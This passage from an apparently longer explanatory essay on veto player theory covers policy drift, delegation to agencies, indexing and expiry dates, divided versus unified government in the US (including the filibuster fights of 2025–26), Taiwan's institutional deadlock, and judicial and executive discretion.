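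Inflation pushes in the same direction nearly every year, which gives one side a lasting advantage. Suppose it lowers the outcome by 1 point a year, starting from 55. For five years the player at 50 blocks every correction while the outcome moves closer to what he wants. Once it falls to 49, he will accept a rise to just under 51. If the players make such small repairs whenever they can, the outcome stays near 50. The player at 60 could refuse these repairs until the outcome reaches 40, when the other player would accept almost 60, but she would have to put up with ten more years of decline first.

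Other changes make an old rule worse for everyone. A safety standard for machines that nobody uses any more may protect no one and still cost money. *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* models policies that fit the world less and less well over time. Suppose the rule still yields 55, but its poor fit bothers each player as much as 4 extra points of distance would. The player at 50 would then accept a well-fitting new rule at anything below 59, and the player at 60 would accept anything above 51, so they can now replace a policy that was inside the core. This kind of change helps the agenda setter, who can move the new law nearly 4 points in their own favour.

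### Handing the rule to an agency

Callander and Krehbiel ask whether legislators who disagree could prevent drift by letting an agency adjust the rule. In their model, everyone knows the state of the world today, and next year it will move up or down by the same amount with equal probability. Each player's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and their ideal point. A player therefore prefers a guaranteed outcome of 55 to an even chance of 45 or 65, unless the swings bring some other benefit.

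Suppose the players are at 40 and 70, the rule yields 55, and next year's shock will be 10 points up or down. If they keep the rule, the outcome will be 45 or 65. Both outcomes are inside the core, so the players will not correct either one. An agency with full discretion would move the outcome to its own ideal point each year. The table shows the losses of the player at 40.

| Choice | Loss this year | Average loss next year | Total |
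|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule | 225 | 325 | 550 |
| Agency that wants 55 | 225 | 225 | 450 |
| Agency that wants 56 | 256 | 256 | 512 |
| Agency that wants 57 | 289 | 289 | 578 |

The player at 40 will accept an agency that wants 56, even though this is further from his ideal point than the present outcome, because it removes the risk of 65. He refuses one that wants 57. The player at 70 applies the same reasoning from the other side. So although the two can't agree on a new rule, both will let an agency change it if the agency wants an outcome between about 53.4 and 56.6.

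The legislators in this model delegate to an agency that knows no more than they do, because they can't trust each other to undo a shock. They could promise to restore the outcome to 55 after any shock, but the player at 40 would break the promise if the outcome fell to 45, and the player at 70 would break it if the outcome rose to 65, because each would prefer the new outcome. Once they have given the agency the power to correct the outcome, each can veto an attempt by the other to take that power back. Without the agency, the same vetoes would have let the outcome drift.

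Legislators may still limit the agency in a way that leaves some drift in place. Suppose a legislator at 45 writes the law, the players at 40 and 70 must accept it, and the agency wants 55. By Callander and Krehbiel's formulas, the legislator does best by forbidding the agency to set the rule above about 59.4. If a shock then takes 10 points off the outcome, the agency can raise it only to 49.4. The player at 70 loses exactly as much on average as under the old rule, so he has no reason to refuse. The legislator gets outcomes closer to her own wishes, but the three together lose some of the benefit of steadier outcomes.

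The result depends on shocks that could go in either direction. If everyone knew that next year's shock would be 10 points down, the player at 40 would expect losses of 225 and 25 from keeping the rule, or 250 in total, compared with 450 from an agency that wants 55, so he would keep the rule. This may partly explain why Congress lets the Federal Reserve set interest rates but has not let anyone else adjust the minimum wage, since opponents of a higher wage know that inflation will reduce its real value if the law stays the same. The model also assumes that the agency's preferences are known and never change, but a new president can often appoint someone with different preferences.

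### Refusing a change that everyone wants now

Sometimes the players all agree that a different policy would be better this year, but still keep the old one. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, explain why. In their model, preferences change over time, and whatever the players last agreed on stays in force until they agree on something else. A player may therefore refuse a useful change because it would be hard to undo.

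Suppose two parties must agree on whether unemployment benefits are high or low. The economy is in recession or in a boom each year, with equal probability. The table shows how much each party prefers high benefits to low ones:

| | Recession | Boom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing party | +11 | −9 | +1 |
| Right-wing party | +9 | −11 | −1 |

Both parties want high benefits in a recession and low ones in a boom. But suppose each expects any change to be permanent. If benefits are low when a recession comes, the right-wing party would gain 9 this year from raising them and then lose an average of 1 in every later year. If it looks more than nine years ahead and cares about those years as much as this one, it refuses. If benefits are high when a boom comes, the left-wing party refuses to cut them for the same reason. Each refusal confirms the other party's expectation, and benefits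 never change.

If each party trusted the other to follow the economy, they would agree on every change, because neither would fear being stuck with the new policy. Occasional real disagreements can destroy this trust. A party that expects to disagree next year refuses some changes it would otherwise accept, to keep the status quo it would want then. The other party sees this and becomes more cautious too. Dziuda and Loeper show that under certain conditions this can lead to complete gridlock, even between parties with very similar preferences, if they are patient enough.

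The governing parties in Andersson and Lindvall's work had a similar fear during a banking crisis. Tsebelis's geometric model omits this fear because its players compare a proposal only with the present status quo. The distance between such parties on a left-right scale would therefore be a poor guide to how often they fail to respond to a shock.

### Is drift deliberate?

In a passage that Callander and Krehbiel quote, Hacker and Pierson define drift more narrowly. They say a policy drifts only if policymakers recognize the alternatives and still fail to update it, because of pressure from "intense minority interests" or because someone exploits a veto point. Drift in this sense is deliberate, so an out-of-date rule isn't enough to show that it has occurred. The broader definition leaves open whether anyone intended it. In his 2004 article, Hacker argued that some of the decline in protection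 was inadvertent and that some reflected a strategy by opponents of the welfare state.

Lawmakers have tried to raise the federal minimum wage and failed, so mere neglect doesn't explain why it hasn't changed. If they had only neglected it, an increase should have passed easily once somebody drew attention to the problem. The House passed a bill for a $15 minimum wage in 2019, but the Senate never voted on it. In March 2021 the Senate voted 58 to 42 against adding a $15 minimum wage to a spending bill, and eight members of the Democratic caucus voted with the majority.

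That still doesn't prove organised interests were responsible. Some opponents believe a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Saltsman says employment in California's fast-food restaurants fell by 3 percent after the state introduced a $20 minimum for them in 2024. Supporters have also disagreed about the figure. In 2021 Manchin favoured $11, and the Republican senators Mitt Romney and Tom Cotton proposed $10 with compulsory checks on workers' immigration status. The Week reports that Democrats are still divided over whether to aim for $15, $20 or more.

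Better evidence would come from cases where a legislator's voters want one thing and a lobby wants another. In 2020, about 61 percent of Florida's voters approved a $15 state minimum wage. Four months later, both of Florida's senators voted against a federal one. This suggests that legislators can block an update their voters want, but the senators may have been following their own beliefs or their party rather than employers. Records of who lobbied them, and whether they changed position afterwards, would help distinguish these explanations.

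Another approach is to compare how the same legislature treats drift that hurts different people. The alternative minimum tax was meant to stop rich Americans from avoiding income tax. Congress had not tied its thresholds to prices, so inflation threatened to bring in millions of less wealthy families. Congress passed temporary fixes through the 2000s and indexed the tax permanently in January 2013, so it could update a rule when comfortable taxpayers stood to lose. This fits Hacker and Pierson's account, but it also fits veto player theory, because few people in either party wanted the tax to spread. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need cases where legislators disagreed to about the same degree, but the losers were well organised in some and not in others.

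Drift also changes what people fight for. Congress has made no major change to the law on private-sector unions since 1959, and that law largely prevents states from writing their own. As unions shrank, campaigners turned to questions that states and cities could still decide. Fast-food workers in New York went on strike in 2012 for $15 an hour and a union. Many states and cities later raised their minimum wages, but they couldn't give the workers new rights to organise. These local victories may have made a rise in the federal minimum wage harder to win, because workers in the states with the strongest campaigns no longer need one.

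### Indexing and expiry dates

Lawmakers can reduce drift by deciding in advance what will happen if nobody agrees on a change later. Their choice affects who benefits from a veto:

| Minimum wage law | If nobody agrees on a change | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | its real value falls with inflation | those who want a lower minimum |
| Indexed to prices | its real value stays the same | those who like the present value |
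| Expires after ten years | there is no minimum after that | those who want none |

Indexing ties a sum to a measure such as consumer prices. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress indexes Social Security, the federal pension programme. Before automatic increases began in 1975, Congress had to vote for every rise. Now anyone who wants to reduce the real value of pensions needs the consent of the other veto players, any of whom can block the cut.

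This also explains why indexing is hard to introduce. In the example with players at 50 and 60, the player at 50 expects inflation to lower the outcome to his position, so he won't agree to index it at 55 unless he gets something in return. He might agree to index it at 51, and the player at 60 might accept that if she expected nothing better. If prices were as likely to fall as to rise, both could welcome indexing as insurance, for the same reason that both would accept Callander and Krehbiel's agency.

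An index protects only against the change it measures. If wages rise faster than prices, a minimum wage tied to prices will still affect fewer and fewer workers. Indexing can also cause increases at a bad time. When imported oil becomes more expensive, the country becomes poorer but prices rise, so an indexed benefit goes up unless the veto players agree to stop it.

How well indexing protects a policy depends on who can suspend it. Since 1977, British law has raised the main income tax allowances with prices unless parliament decides otherwise. Parliament has held the basic personal allowance at £12,570 since 2021, which brings more people into tax as their pay rises. The government had to propose the freeze openly, but its majority could pass it. In the United States, suspending Social Security increases would need the agreement of several veto players, while the minimum wage, which is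 not indexed, lost value without any vote.

Expiry dates address the fear that Dziuda and Loeper describe. If the right-wing party can agree to high unemployment benefits for one year only, it gains 9 in the recession and doesn't risk having to keep them in a boom. The parties can do the same in each recession and get the policy they both want every year. They may still argue about which policy should return when the temporary one ends, because in a year when they disagree, a default of low benefits helps the right-wing party and a default of high benefits would help the left-wing one.

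When a law has an expiry date, its supporters also have to win consent again to keep it. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. In 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal to another bill, but that bill failed, and the ban lapsed without its opponents having to repeal it.

An expiry date can push players towards a deal if the default is bad for most of them, but it gives more power to whoever minds the default least. The tax cuts Congress passed under George W. Bush were due to end in December 2012. Republicans wanted to keep all of them, while President Obama wanted to end those on household income above $250,000. If nothing passed, taxes would rise for nearly everyone. Congress kept the cuts for individuals earning up to $400,000 and couples earning up to $450,000, and let the top rate rise on income above those limits. Without an expiry date, the Republican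 majority in the House could have kept every cut by blocking any new law.

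## Do checks survive when one party holds every office?

The president, the House and the Senate each have a veto over American laws, whichever party controls them. Under Tsebelis's absorption rule, those vetoes limit policy only if the three want different things. Suppose the House's ideal point is 68, the president's is 70 and the Senate's is 72. The core runs from 68 to 72, so they can agree to change any policy outside that narrow range. If another party then wins the House and wants 30, the core runs from 30 to 72, even though the constitution hasn't changed.

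The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes also argue, in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), that the branches of American government check each other mainly when different parties control them. Madison had expected ambition to make office-holders defend their own branch against the others, but Levinson and Pildes argue that it ties most politicians to their party instead. A senator from the president's party shares his party label and many of his voters, so she may lose her seat if he fails, and she gains little by obstructing him.

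The argument that one-party control weakens checks is strongest if members of the party agree with one another and the minority party has no veto. If either condition fails, a party that holds every office may still be unable to do much of what it promised.

### Counting important laws

In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew of Yale University tested whether divided government produces few important laws, as political scientists had long expected. He listed 267 important laws from 1947 to 1990, using journalists' end-of-session reviews and the later judgements of policy specialists. According to TIME's *Will a Divided Congress Mean Gridlock?*, Congress passed an average of 13 major laws under unified government and 12 under divided government. Mayhew has since extended the list to 2022, in *List of important enactments, 2021-2022*.

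If one-party control removed most of the checks on lawmaking, the gap between unified and divided government should be much wider than one law. But both parties were deeply divided for most of the period Mayhew studied. Conservative Southern Democrats often voted with Republicans, so a president could not count on Congress's support even when his party controlled it. Levinson and Pildes could therefore accept Mayhew's result and still expect one-party control to matter more now.

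Howell, Adler and colleagues (2000), in *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94*, found opposite results for Mayhew's two kinds of source. Congress passed about 30 percent fewer landmark laws under divided government as judged by people writing at the time, but more as judged by specialists looking back. Combining the two lists hid both differences. Howell and colleagues think contemporary judgements are better for studying the politics of Congress, which is reasonable, though journalists may expect great things of a unified government and describe its laws accordingly.

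They then graded all 17,663 public laws of the period by importance. Divided government had no substantial effect on the number of important laws that fell short of landmarks, and Congress passed more trivial laws when government was divided. These results fit Tsebelis's theory better than Mayhew's total does, because the theory is about significant changes.

The longest record, from 1789 to 2010, also points to a real but limited effect. *Divided Government and Significant Legislation* (Ansolabehere, Palmer and Schneer, 2018) found that unified government was associated with one additional significant law per Congress in the nineteenth century and four in the twentieth. But unified government could not explain the broad rises and falls in lawmaking. For example, Richard Nixon had far more success with a Democratic Congress in 1969 than William McKinley had with a Republican one in 1897.

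### Counting the failures too

A count of laws doesn't reveal how many problems Congress left unsolved. Sarah Binder, a political scientist, therefore used editorials in The New York Times to list the issues of the day, and calculated the share on which Congress failed to act. The choice matters if divided governments face longer agendas, as in this invented example:

| Government | Issues on the agenda | Laws passed | Share that failed |
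|---|---|---|---|
| Unified | 20 | 12 | 40% |
| Divided | 30 | 12 | 60% |

The divided government did as well as the unified one by Mayhew's method, but much worse by Binder's. Binder found that a larger share of issues did fail under divided government, and that disagreement between the House and the Senate also mattered. George Edwards, Andrew Barrett and Jeffrey Peake also counted failures, and found that a larger number of important bills failed under divided government. Jones (2001), in *Party Polarization and Legislative Gridlock*, called the overall evidence mixed.

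Binder's measure can count the same disagreement more than once, because unsolved problems tend to stay on the agenda. If Congress fails to reform immigration law for ten years, that can count as five failures, one for each two-year Congress. A newspaper's editors may also demand more action on some subjects than the public does.

### Krehbiel's pivots

In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), Keith Krehbiel offered an explanation for Mayhew's result. He argued that passing a law in the United States takes so much more than a majority that winning every office rarely gives a party enough votes. His model leaves out party labels and uses only legislators' positions on a line.

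Suppose the 100 senators are numbered from left to right, each senator's ideal point is the same as their number, and House members are spread out in the same way. A bill needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster. As with Tsebelis's seven legislators, its passage depends on the most reluctant member whose vote it needs. That is senator 41 if the bill moves policy to the right, and senator 60 if it moves policy to the left.

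A president who dislikes the bill raises the requirement to 67 votes by vetoing it. A president at 20 will veto most moves to the right. Overriding that veto requires the support of all senators from 34 to 100, so the outcome depends on senator 34. If a president at 80 vetoes a move to the left, the outcome depends on senator 67.

| President's ideal point | Needed for a move right | Needed for a move left | Core |
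|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | senator 34 | senator 60 | 34 to 60 |
| 80 | senator 41 | senator 67 | 41 to 67 |

Policies between 41 and 60 stay where they are under either president, but some policies near the edge of that range can change when a new president takes office. Suppose existing policy is at 38 and a president at 80 replaces one at 20. Senators 41 to 100 would now accept any policy between 38 and 44, so policy can shift by almost 6 points. It is then inside the new core, and the government cannot move it again until another election changes who the pivotal senators are.

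Real senators cluster by party, which makes the filibuster even more important. Suppose 47 senators are at 25, while the other 53, the House majority and the president are all at 75. Senator 41 is now at 25 and refuses every move to the right, so the core runs from 25 to 75. Without the filibuster, the majority could move any policy to 75, and the core would be that single point.

Krehbiel and the two law professors disagree less here than they seem to. The pivotal senator who blocks a unified government usually belongs to the other party, so the check still comes from party division. The filibuster lets a party use that check even when it holds neither the presidency nor a majority in either chamber of Congress.

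### Why majorities fail to pass their own plans

Levinson and Pildes's argument also depends on members of the governing party agreeing with one another. Curry and Lee (2022), in *One Obstacle among Many*, tested this by listing 284 policy goals that majority parties in Congress announced between 1985 and 2020. They took the goals from the leaders' opening speeches and from bills with the numbers that each chamber reserves for its leader's priorities, then used press coverage to judge how much the party achieved.

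| What the majority party got | Unified government | Divided government |
|---|---|---|
| Most of what it wanted | 35% | 15% |
| Some of it | 22% | 34% |
| None of it | 43% | 51% |

The difference in outright failure is small enough to be due to chance. It is also smaller than the method might lead us to expect. When different parties controlled the House and the Senate, Curry and Lee counted both parties' goals, many of which must have conflicted.

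The filibuster caused about a third of the failures under unified government. Curry and Lee's count includes bills that lost a vote and bills that leaders abandoned because they expected to fall short of 60 votes. If all of these bills had passed, the failure rate would have dropped from 43 percent to about 29 percent. Disagreements within the party caused the rest of the failures.

A party that holds the presidency and both chambers of Congress can still fail to pass its own priorities. In 2009 and 2010, Democrats held 256 of the 435 House seats, but so many of them opposed the party's climate bill that it needed Republican votes to pass there. It never reached a vote in the Senate. In 2005, Republicans made private investment accounts within Social Security their top priority, but no committee in either chamber reported a bill. In 2017, they tried to repeal President Obama's health care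 law through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Three Republican senators voted against the last attempt, which failed 49 to 51.

Tsebelis's account of qualified majorities helps explain these defeats. A party with 53 senators that expects no help from the other side needs 50 of its own, plus the vice president's tie-breaking vote. That is 94 percent of its senators, and with a threshold that high, disagreement among them makes change harder.

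The lists of goals have a weakness because leaders choose what to announce. They may promise things that half the party doesn't want, which makes internal disagreement look more common than a list of serious plans would. They may also leave out goals that the filibuster makes hopeless. Curry and Lee acknowledge that legislators change what they do when they expect a filibuster, but their count can't capture all of those changes.

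Unified government has a clearer effect on how much a majority party gets when it succeeds. Majority parties got most of what they wanted more than twice as often under unified government as under divided government, which produced more compromises. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, counted only ten cases in 44 years in which a majority got most of what it wanted over the other party's opposition, nine of them under unified government.

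Curry and Lee found in *Non-Party Government* that the coalitions behind new laws were nearly as bipartisan in recent decades as in the 1970s. That result covers only bills that passed. Bills that only one party supports usually die in the Senate because of the filibuster, so the result is better evidence of what the filibuster requires than of how well the parties get along.

### Washington in 2025 and 2026

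Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2024. Their 53 senators could pass a budget law alone but needed seven votes from outside the party for most other bills.

In July 2025 the Republicans used reconciliation to extend the 2017 tax cuts and reduce spending on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Every Democrat in the Senate and three Republicans voted against the bill, and Vice President Vance broke the 50–50 tie. A fourth Republican could have defeated it. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska obtained special terms for her state before voting in favour. A unified government made a large change that the minority opposed, but it had to satisfy nearly all of its own senators.

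Ordinary spending bills still needed 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats there refused to support a temporary one unless Republicans extended some health insurance subsidies that were due to expire at the end of 2025. Many agencies ran out of money on 1 October and stayed partly closed for 43 days, longer than in any earlier shutdown. Eight members of the Democratic caucus then voted to reopen the government in return for a deal that included a promised vote on the subsidies. The Senate rejected the extension in December, and the subsidies expired. The minority could use its veto to block a spending bill, but not to save a policy that would end by default.

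A simple majority of senators can change how the filibuster works. Democrats ended it for most presidential nominees in 2013, and Republicans did the same for Supreme Court nominees in 2017. By August 2026, President Trump wanted Republicans to end it for legislation too, so they could pass a voter identification bill. Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) reported that John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, did not have the votes to do so. Kevin Cramer, a Republican senator, said that another 25 or 30 people opposed the change without admitting it publicly.

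The Republican senators' resistance is hard to explain if politicians put their party before their institution, since their own party's president was asking them to end the filibuster. But some of the resistance came from thinking about the next election. John Curtis, another Republican senator, warned that if a party ended the filibuster, its agenda "would be guaranteed death come the next majority". Senators who expect to lose power have a reason to protect the minority while they are still in the majority. On this reading, the prospect of the other party taking power restrained a unified government.

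That prospect became real three months later, when Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) cites an Associated Press estimate that they won about 255 House seats. They will have 56 senators from January 2027, which *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) describes as their largest majority since 2009.

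Democrats now disagree among themselves about the filibuster. Vance would break a tie against them, so they need 51 votes to change the rule and can lose five of their senators. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) names four who oppose abolishing it outright. One of them, John Fetterman, promised during his 2022 Senate campaign to eliminate it.

Abolishing the filibuster would change few laws before 2029, because Trump keeps his veto until that January and Democrats are 11 votes short of the 67 needed to override it. In Krehbiel's terms, moving policy left under Trump depends on the 67th senator, who is harder to win over than the 60th. Political Wire's *The End of the Filibuster* (2026) quotes the commentator Jonathan Bernstein, who thinks a party will end the filibuster only when it has unified government and a Senate majority in the mid-50s. He expects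 that to happen if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028. If he is right, the minority party will lose the filibuster when it has no other veto.

### Investigating the executive

A Senate minority can use the filibuster to stop a new law, but not to force an investigation of a president. A chamber or one of its committees normally needs a majority to compel testimony or documents. A party that controls the presidency and both chambers can therefore decline to investigate its own administration, and the minority can't filibuster that decision because there is no bill to block. The table compares what Democrats could do by themselves before and after the midterms.

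| Action | What it takes | 2025–26 | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block most bills | 41 senators | yes | yes |
| Block a reconciliation bill | a majority in either chamber | no | yes |
| Compel testimony | a majority in either chamber | no | yes |
| Reject a judge | 51 senators | no | yes |
| Enact a law despite a veto | two thirds of both chambers | no | no |

Winning Congress gives Democrats much more power to investigate the executive branch but little new power to make laws. By the same reasoning, unified government should weaken oversight more than it weakens the minority party's ability to block legislation.

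The historical evidence is mixed. Mayhew also examined 31 highly publicized congressional investigations of the executive and found them about as common under unified government as under divided government. In 1966, for example, the Democratic chairman of the Senate's foreign relations committee held televised hearings that challenged a Democratic president's war in Vietnam. But Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz later counted investigations more broadly and found that Congress held more of them, and more intensive ones, when government was divided. Their count is stronger evidence than a few famous cases from a period when parties were less disciplined.

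In *Checks and Balances Will Not Save Us*, Steven Taylor (2026) argues that Congress has not constrained the second Trump administration at all. He cites the administration's refusal to spend money that Congress had appropriated and its war with Iran, which Congress had not authorized. It's hard to tell from such cases whether Republicans in Congress were too loyal to object or simply agreed with the president. Taylor's claim is also too strong. In November 2025, four House Republicans joined every Democrat to force a vote on releasing the Justice Department's files about Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender. Four were enough because the Republican majority was so small. Trump had resisted the vote for months, but he signed the bill after the House passed it by 427 to 1.

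Taylor doesn't expect the new Congress to restrain Trump as much as some of its supporters hope. A chamber can vote to hold an official in contempt for ignoring a demand for documents, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. Removing a president takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

Other countries have made oversight depend less on who wins elections. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, can require it to set up a committee of inquiry. Levinson and Pildes favour giving the opposition in Congress stronger powers like this, so that a party could investigate the government without first winning control of a chamber. Unlike a veto, such a power would still let the governing majority pass its laws.

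### Courts, and Taiwan's deadlock

A party that wins the presidency and the Senate gains control of the courts more slowly. Since the rule changes of 2013 and 2017, a president whose party has a bare Senate majority can appoint judges without the other party's help, but federal judges serve for life, so he can fill only vacant seats. Judges also don't need his voters or his party's nomination to keep their jobs, which weakens the motive that Levinson and Pildes describe. Taylor says the courts partly restrained the Trump administration. For instance, the Supreme Court at least temporarily blocked an executive order on elections, although presidents from Trump's party had appointed most of its justices.

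In Taiwan, divided government disabled the Constitutional Court. President Lai Ching-te took office in May 2024 facing an opposition majority in the legislature. Templeman (2026), in *Taiwan's Deadlocked Democracy*, reports that the court is paralysed, important regulatory bodies are vacant and the annual budget is half a year late. The premier, whom the president appoints, has refused to countersign laws that the legislature passed.

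Under Tsebelis's rules, we would not expect a deadlock over Taiwan's legislation. The government can ask the legislature to reconsider a bill, but the legislature can insist on it with the votes of more than half its members, which the opposition parties have. Formally, the opposition can therefore legislate alone. The premier claimed a stronger veto than the constitution describes when he withheld his signature.

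The court stopped functioning because Lai nominates justices but the legislature must approve them. In December 2024 the legislature rejected all seven of his nominees, leaving eight justices for 15 seats, and passed a law requiring at least ten to hear a case. Vetoing an appointment doesn't preserve the status quo as vetoing a law does, because it can leave the seat empty.

Templeman thinks Taiwan's institutions are badly designed for divided government, and that long periods of unified government hid the flaw. He rejects the usual explanations, which blame polarization, Chinese influence or reckless opposition parties. An earlier case supports him. Between 2005 and 2008, when another president lacked a majority, the legislature refused to act on nominations to the Control Yuan, Taiwan's watchdog over officials, leaving it without members for more than three years. But the Constitutional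 Court kept working during that dispute under much the same constitution, so the hostility between today's parties probably matters too.

Some constitutional courts, such as Germany's, keep judges in office after their terms end until their successors take over, so the court can still rule while the parties are deadlocked over a replacement.

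## Who decides when the legislature is blocked

When a legislature can't agree on a new law, the old one stays in force, but judges and officials still have to decide what it means. Tsebelis predicts that they have more freedom to interpret it when there are more veto players and those players' preferences are further apart, because the players are then less likely to agree on a law that overrides the interpretation.

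### How far a court can go

Suppose players at 40 and 70 agree on a law meant to produce an outcome of 55, but a court interprets it to produce 65. The player at 40 wants to restore the original meaning, but the player at 70 prefers 65 and refuses. The court could have chosen any outcome in the core, from 40 to 70, and at least one player would have blocked any given attempt to change it.

The court has less freedom outside the core. If it chose 80, both players would prefer any outcome between 60 and 80, so they could pass a law to overrule it. A court that wants 80 therefore does best to choose 70.

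| Veto players | Rulings they can't overrule | Best safe ruling for a court that wants 80 |
|---|---|---|
| One, at 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Two, at 50 and 60 | 50 to 60 | 60 |
| Two, at 40 and 70 | 40 to 70 | 70 |

The same reasoning applies to an agency that interprets a law. Legislators' disagreement gives the agency this freedom whether they want it or not, whereas the legislators in Callander and Krehbiel's model grant it on purpose.

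A ruling that interprets the constitution is harder to reverse than one that interprets a law, because even a united legislature can't overrule it with an ordinary law. Tsebelis cites the US Supreme Court's decisions on school segregation and abortion as examples of judges acting where politicians could not. Those decisions interpreted the Constitution, so Congress couldn't have overruled them with an ordinary law even if it had been a single veto player. They fit his argument only if the relevant veto players are the ones who must agree to a constitutional amendment. He adds that a court can sometimes choose whether to base a decision on the constitution or on a law, but that politicians may reconsider the court's role if it always relies on the constitution.

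### Judges in the European Union

*The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union*, by Tsebelis and Garrett, argues that the European Court of Justice was the main force behind integration while governments acted by unanimity. After qualified majority voting began in 1987, a single government could no longer protect the court's interpretation of an ordinary EU law by vetoing changes to that law. The court kept its freedom to interpret the treaties, because every government still had to agree to change them.

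*The Politics of European Federalism* (Bednar, Ferejohn and Garrett 2007, first published in 1996) studied how such changes affected relations between the member states and Brussels. According to Tsebelis, it found that the court became less activist after 1987, as his theory predicts. But the court had established its most important doctrines in the 1960s, including the rule that European law overrides national law, so it may simply have had less left to do. A better test would be whether its rulings on ordinary laws became more cautious while its rulings on the treaties did not.

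Deadlock doesn't always give unelected bodies more influence. When governments had to agree unanimously, the European Commission, which carries out EU laws, should have had wide freedom to interpret them. But Tsebelis and Garrett point out that governments passed too few laws for the Commission to use that freedom much, while the court could still work from the treaties.

Tsebelis and Garrett expected both bodies to regain freedom in the 1990s, when the European Parliament acquired a veto over more laws. Tsebelis (2005), in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCS*, made a similar argument about the Treaty of Nice. He calculated that only 3.6 percent of the possible combinations of 25 governments had enough votes to pass a law under its rules, compared with 22.5 percent under the 2003 proposal and about 10 percent under the 2004 compromise. These figures count every combination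 equally, but he acknowledges that governments that agree with one another could form the same few winning coalitions repeatedly.

Evidence from other countries is similar. Tsebelis reports that Nicos Alivizatos found the most active judges in countries with many veto players. But people who distrust concentrated power may design a constitution with both strong courts and several veto players, so deadlock may not be what makes the judges active.

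### The German central bank

In *Federalism and Central Bank Autonomy*, Lohmann (1992) analysed the monetary policy of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, between 1960 and 1989. She concluded that the bank's independence in practice varied with which parties controlled the federal institutions that could block a change. Tsebelis takes this as evidence that the bank had more freedom when different majorities controlled the two parliamentary chambers, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat.

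In *Comment on Susanne Lohmann*, Vaubel objects that the Bundesrat may not have had a veto over the bank. In a 1962 case on another matter, the Constitutional Court remarked that the Bundestag could change the Bundesbank law without the Bundesrat's consent. Vaubel thinks voters protected the bank's independence, because they would have punished any government that took it away.

He also criticizes Lohmann's main measure, which counts how many Bundesrat votes supported the government. If only a majority matters, a rise from 30 to 40 percent should make no difference. When she measured majorities instead, her model explained less than a simple one in which monetary policy follows the election calendar. Her statistical result is therefore weak support for Tsebelis. Disagreement may have helped the bank in another way. *A State within the State* concludes that the bank kept its autonomy in the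 1957 law mainly because a dispute over federalism was unresolved.

### Can legislators write laws that leave no room?

Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell reach nearly the opposite conclusion about agencies. They argue that American laws contain far more detailed rules for officials than British laws do. Legislators who expect to lose power have a reason to write such rules when many veto players will make the rules hard to repeal. In Britain the next government could repeal them easily. Moe and Caldwell therefore expect American agencies to have less freedom than British ones.

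If the players at 40 and 70 let an agency choose only policies from 52 to 58, its range shrinks from 30 points to 6. Tsebelis replies that they can write such limits only if they agree on them. If they also disagree about procedures, or about which institutions should be in charge, they will pass a vague law that leaves the agency plenty of discretion. He adds that a British government doesn't need detailed laws, because ministers can tell officials what to do.

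This is a reasonable answer, but it means many veto players could produce either a tightly controlled agency or a free one. To test it, a researcher would have to measure how much the legislators disagreed before they wrote the law. Detailed limits also need somebody to enforce them, often a court, which may have some freedom of its own.

### Presidents acting alone

An American president can direct the government without a vote in Congress by issuing an executive order, which must rest on the Constitution or an existing law. William Howell argued in *Power without Persuasion* (2003) that the obstacles that stop a president from getting laws passed also protect the actions he takes without Congress.

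In Krehbiel's line of 100 senators, suppose existing policy is at 50 and the president is at 80. He can't get a law passed that moves policy to the right, because senator 41 will refuse. If an old law lets him set the policy himself, he can move it to 67. Congress would need senator 67's vote to reverse this over his veto, and senator 67 would not agree. An order at 80 would be less safe, because senators 1 to 67 would all prefer something slightly lower.

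In *Checks in the Balance* (2021), Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower argue that Congress has other ways to restrain a president, such as hearings and budget cuts, if it has enough staff and expertise to use them. They argue that presidents who faced a hostile Congress held back more after Congress built up this capacity in the mid-twentieth century.

Executive orders carry consecutive numbers, so they are easy to count from official records. Number 14193 was one of the orders that imposed tariffs in February 2025. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), dated 3 June, was number 14410, so President Trump had issued 217 more in sixteen months. Ballotpedia puts his second-term average at 197 a year, and States United's *Executive (Dis)Order* puts Barack Obama's average at about 35 a year.

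| President | Orders per year | Years in which his party held both chambers |
|---|---|---|
| Franklin Roosevelt | 307 | all |
| Obama | about 35 | 2 of 8 |
| Trump, first term | 55 | 2 of 4 |
| Biden | 41 | 2 of 4 |
| Trump, second term | 197 | both so far |

Obama faced more deadlock between the parties than Roosevelt did but issued fewer executive orders, so deadlock doesn't explain how many orders presidents issue. The filibuster blocked much of Trump's programme, but it doesn't explain why he issued orders more often than Obama or Biden, who faced it too. Bolton and Thrower's explanation fits the figures better, since a president has little to fear from a Congress that his own party controls. But a count gives a minor administrative order the same weight as one that changes the whole economy, and many of Roosevelt's orders were routine.

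The two views lead to different predictions for 2027, when Trump will face Democratic majorities in both chambers, elected in November 2026. He should issue more orders that replace laws he can't pass if deadlock drives presidents to act alone, and fewer if a capable and hostile Congress restrains them.

Executive Order 14410 concerns officials whose jobs influence policy. The administration wants to be able to dismiss them more easily. Disagreement among veto players may protect an agency from a new law, but that helps little if the president can replace the agency's staff.

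### The emergency tariffs

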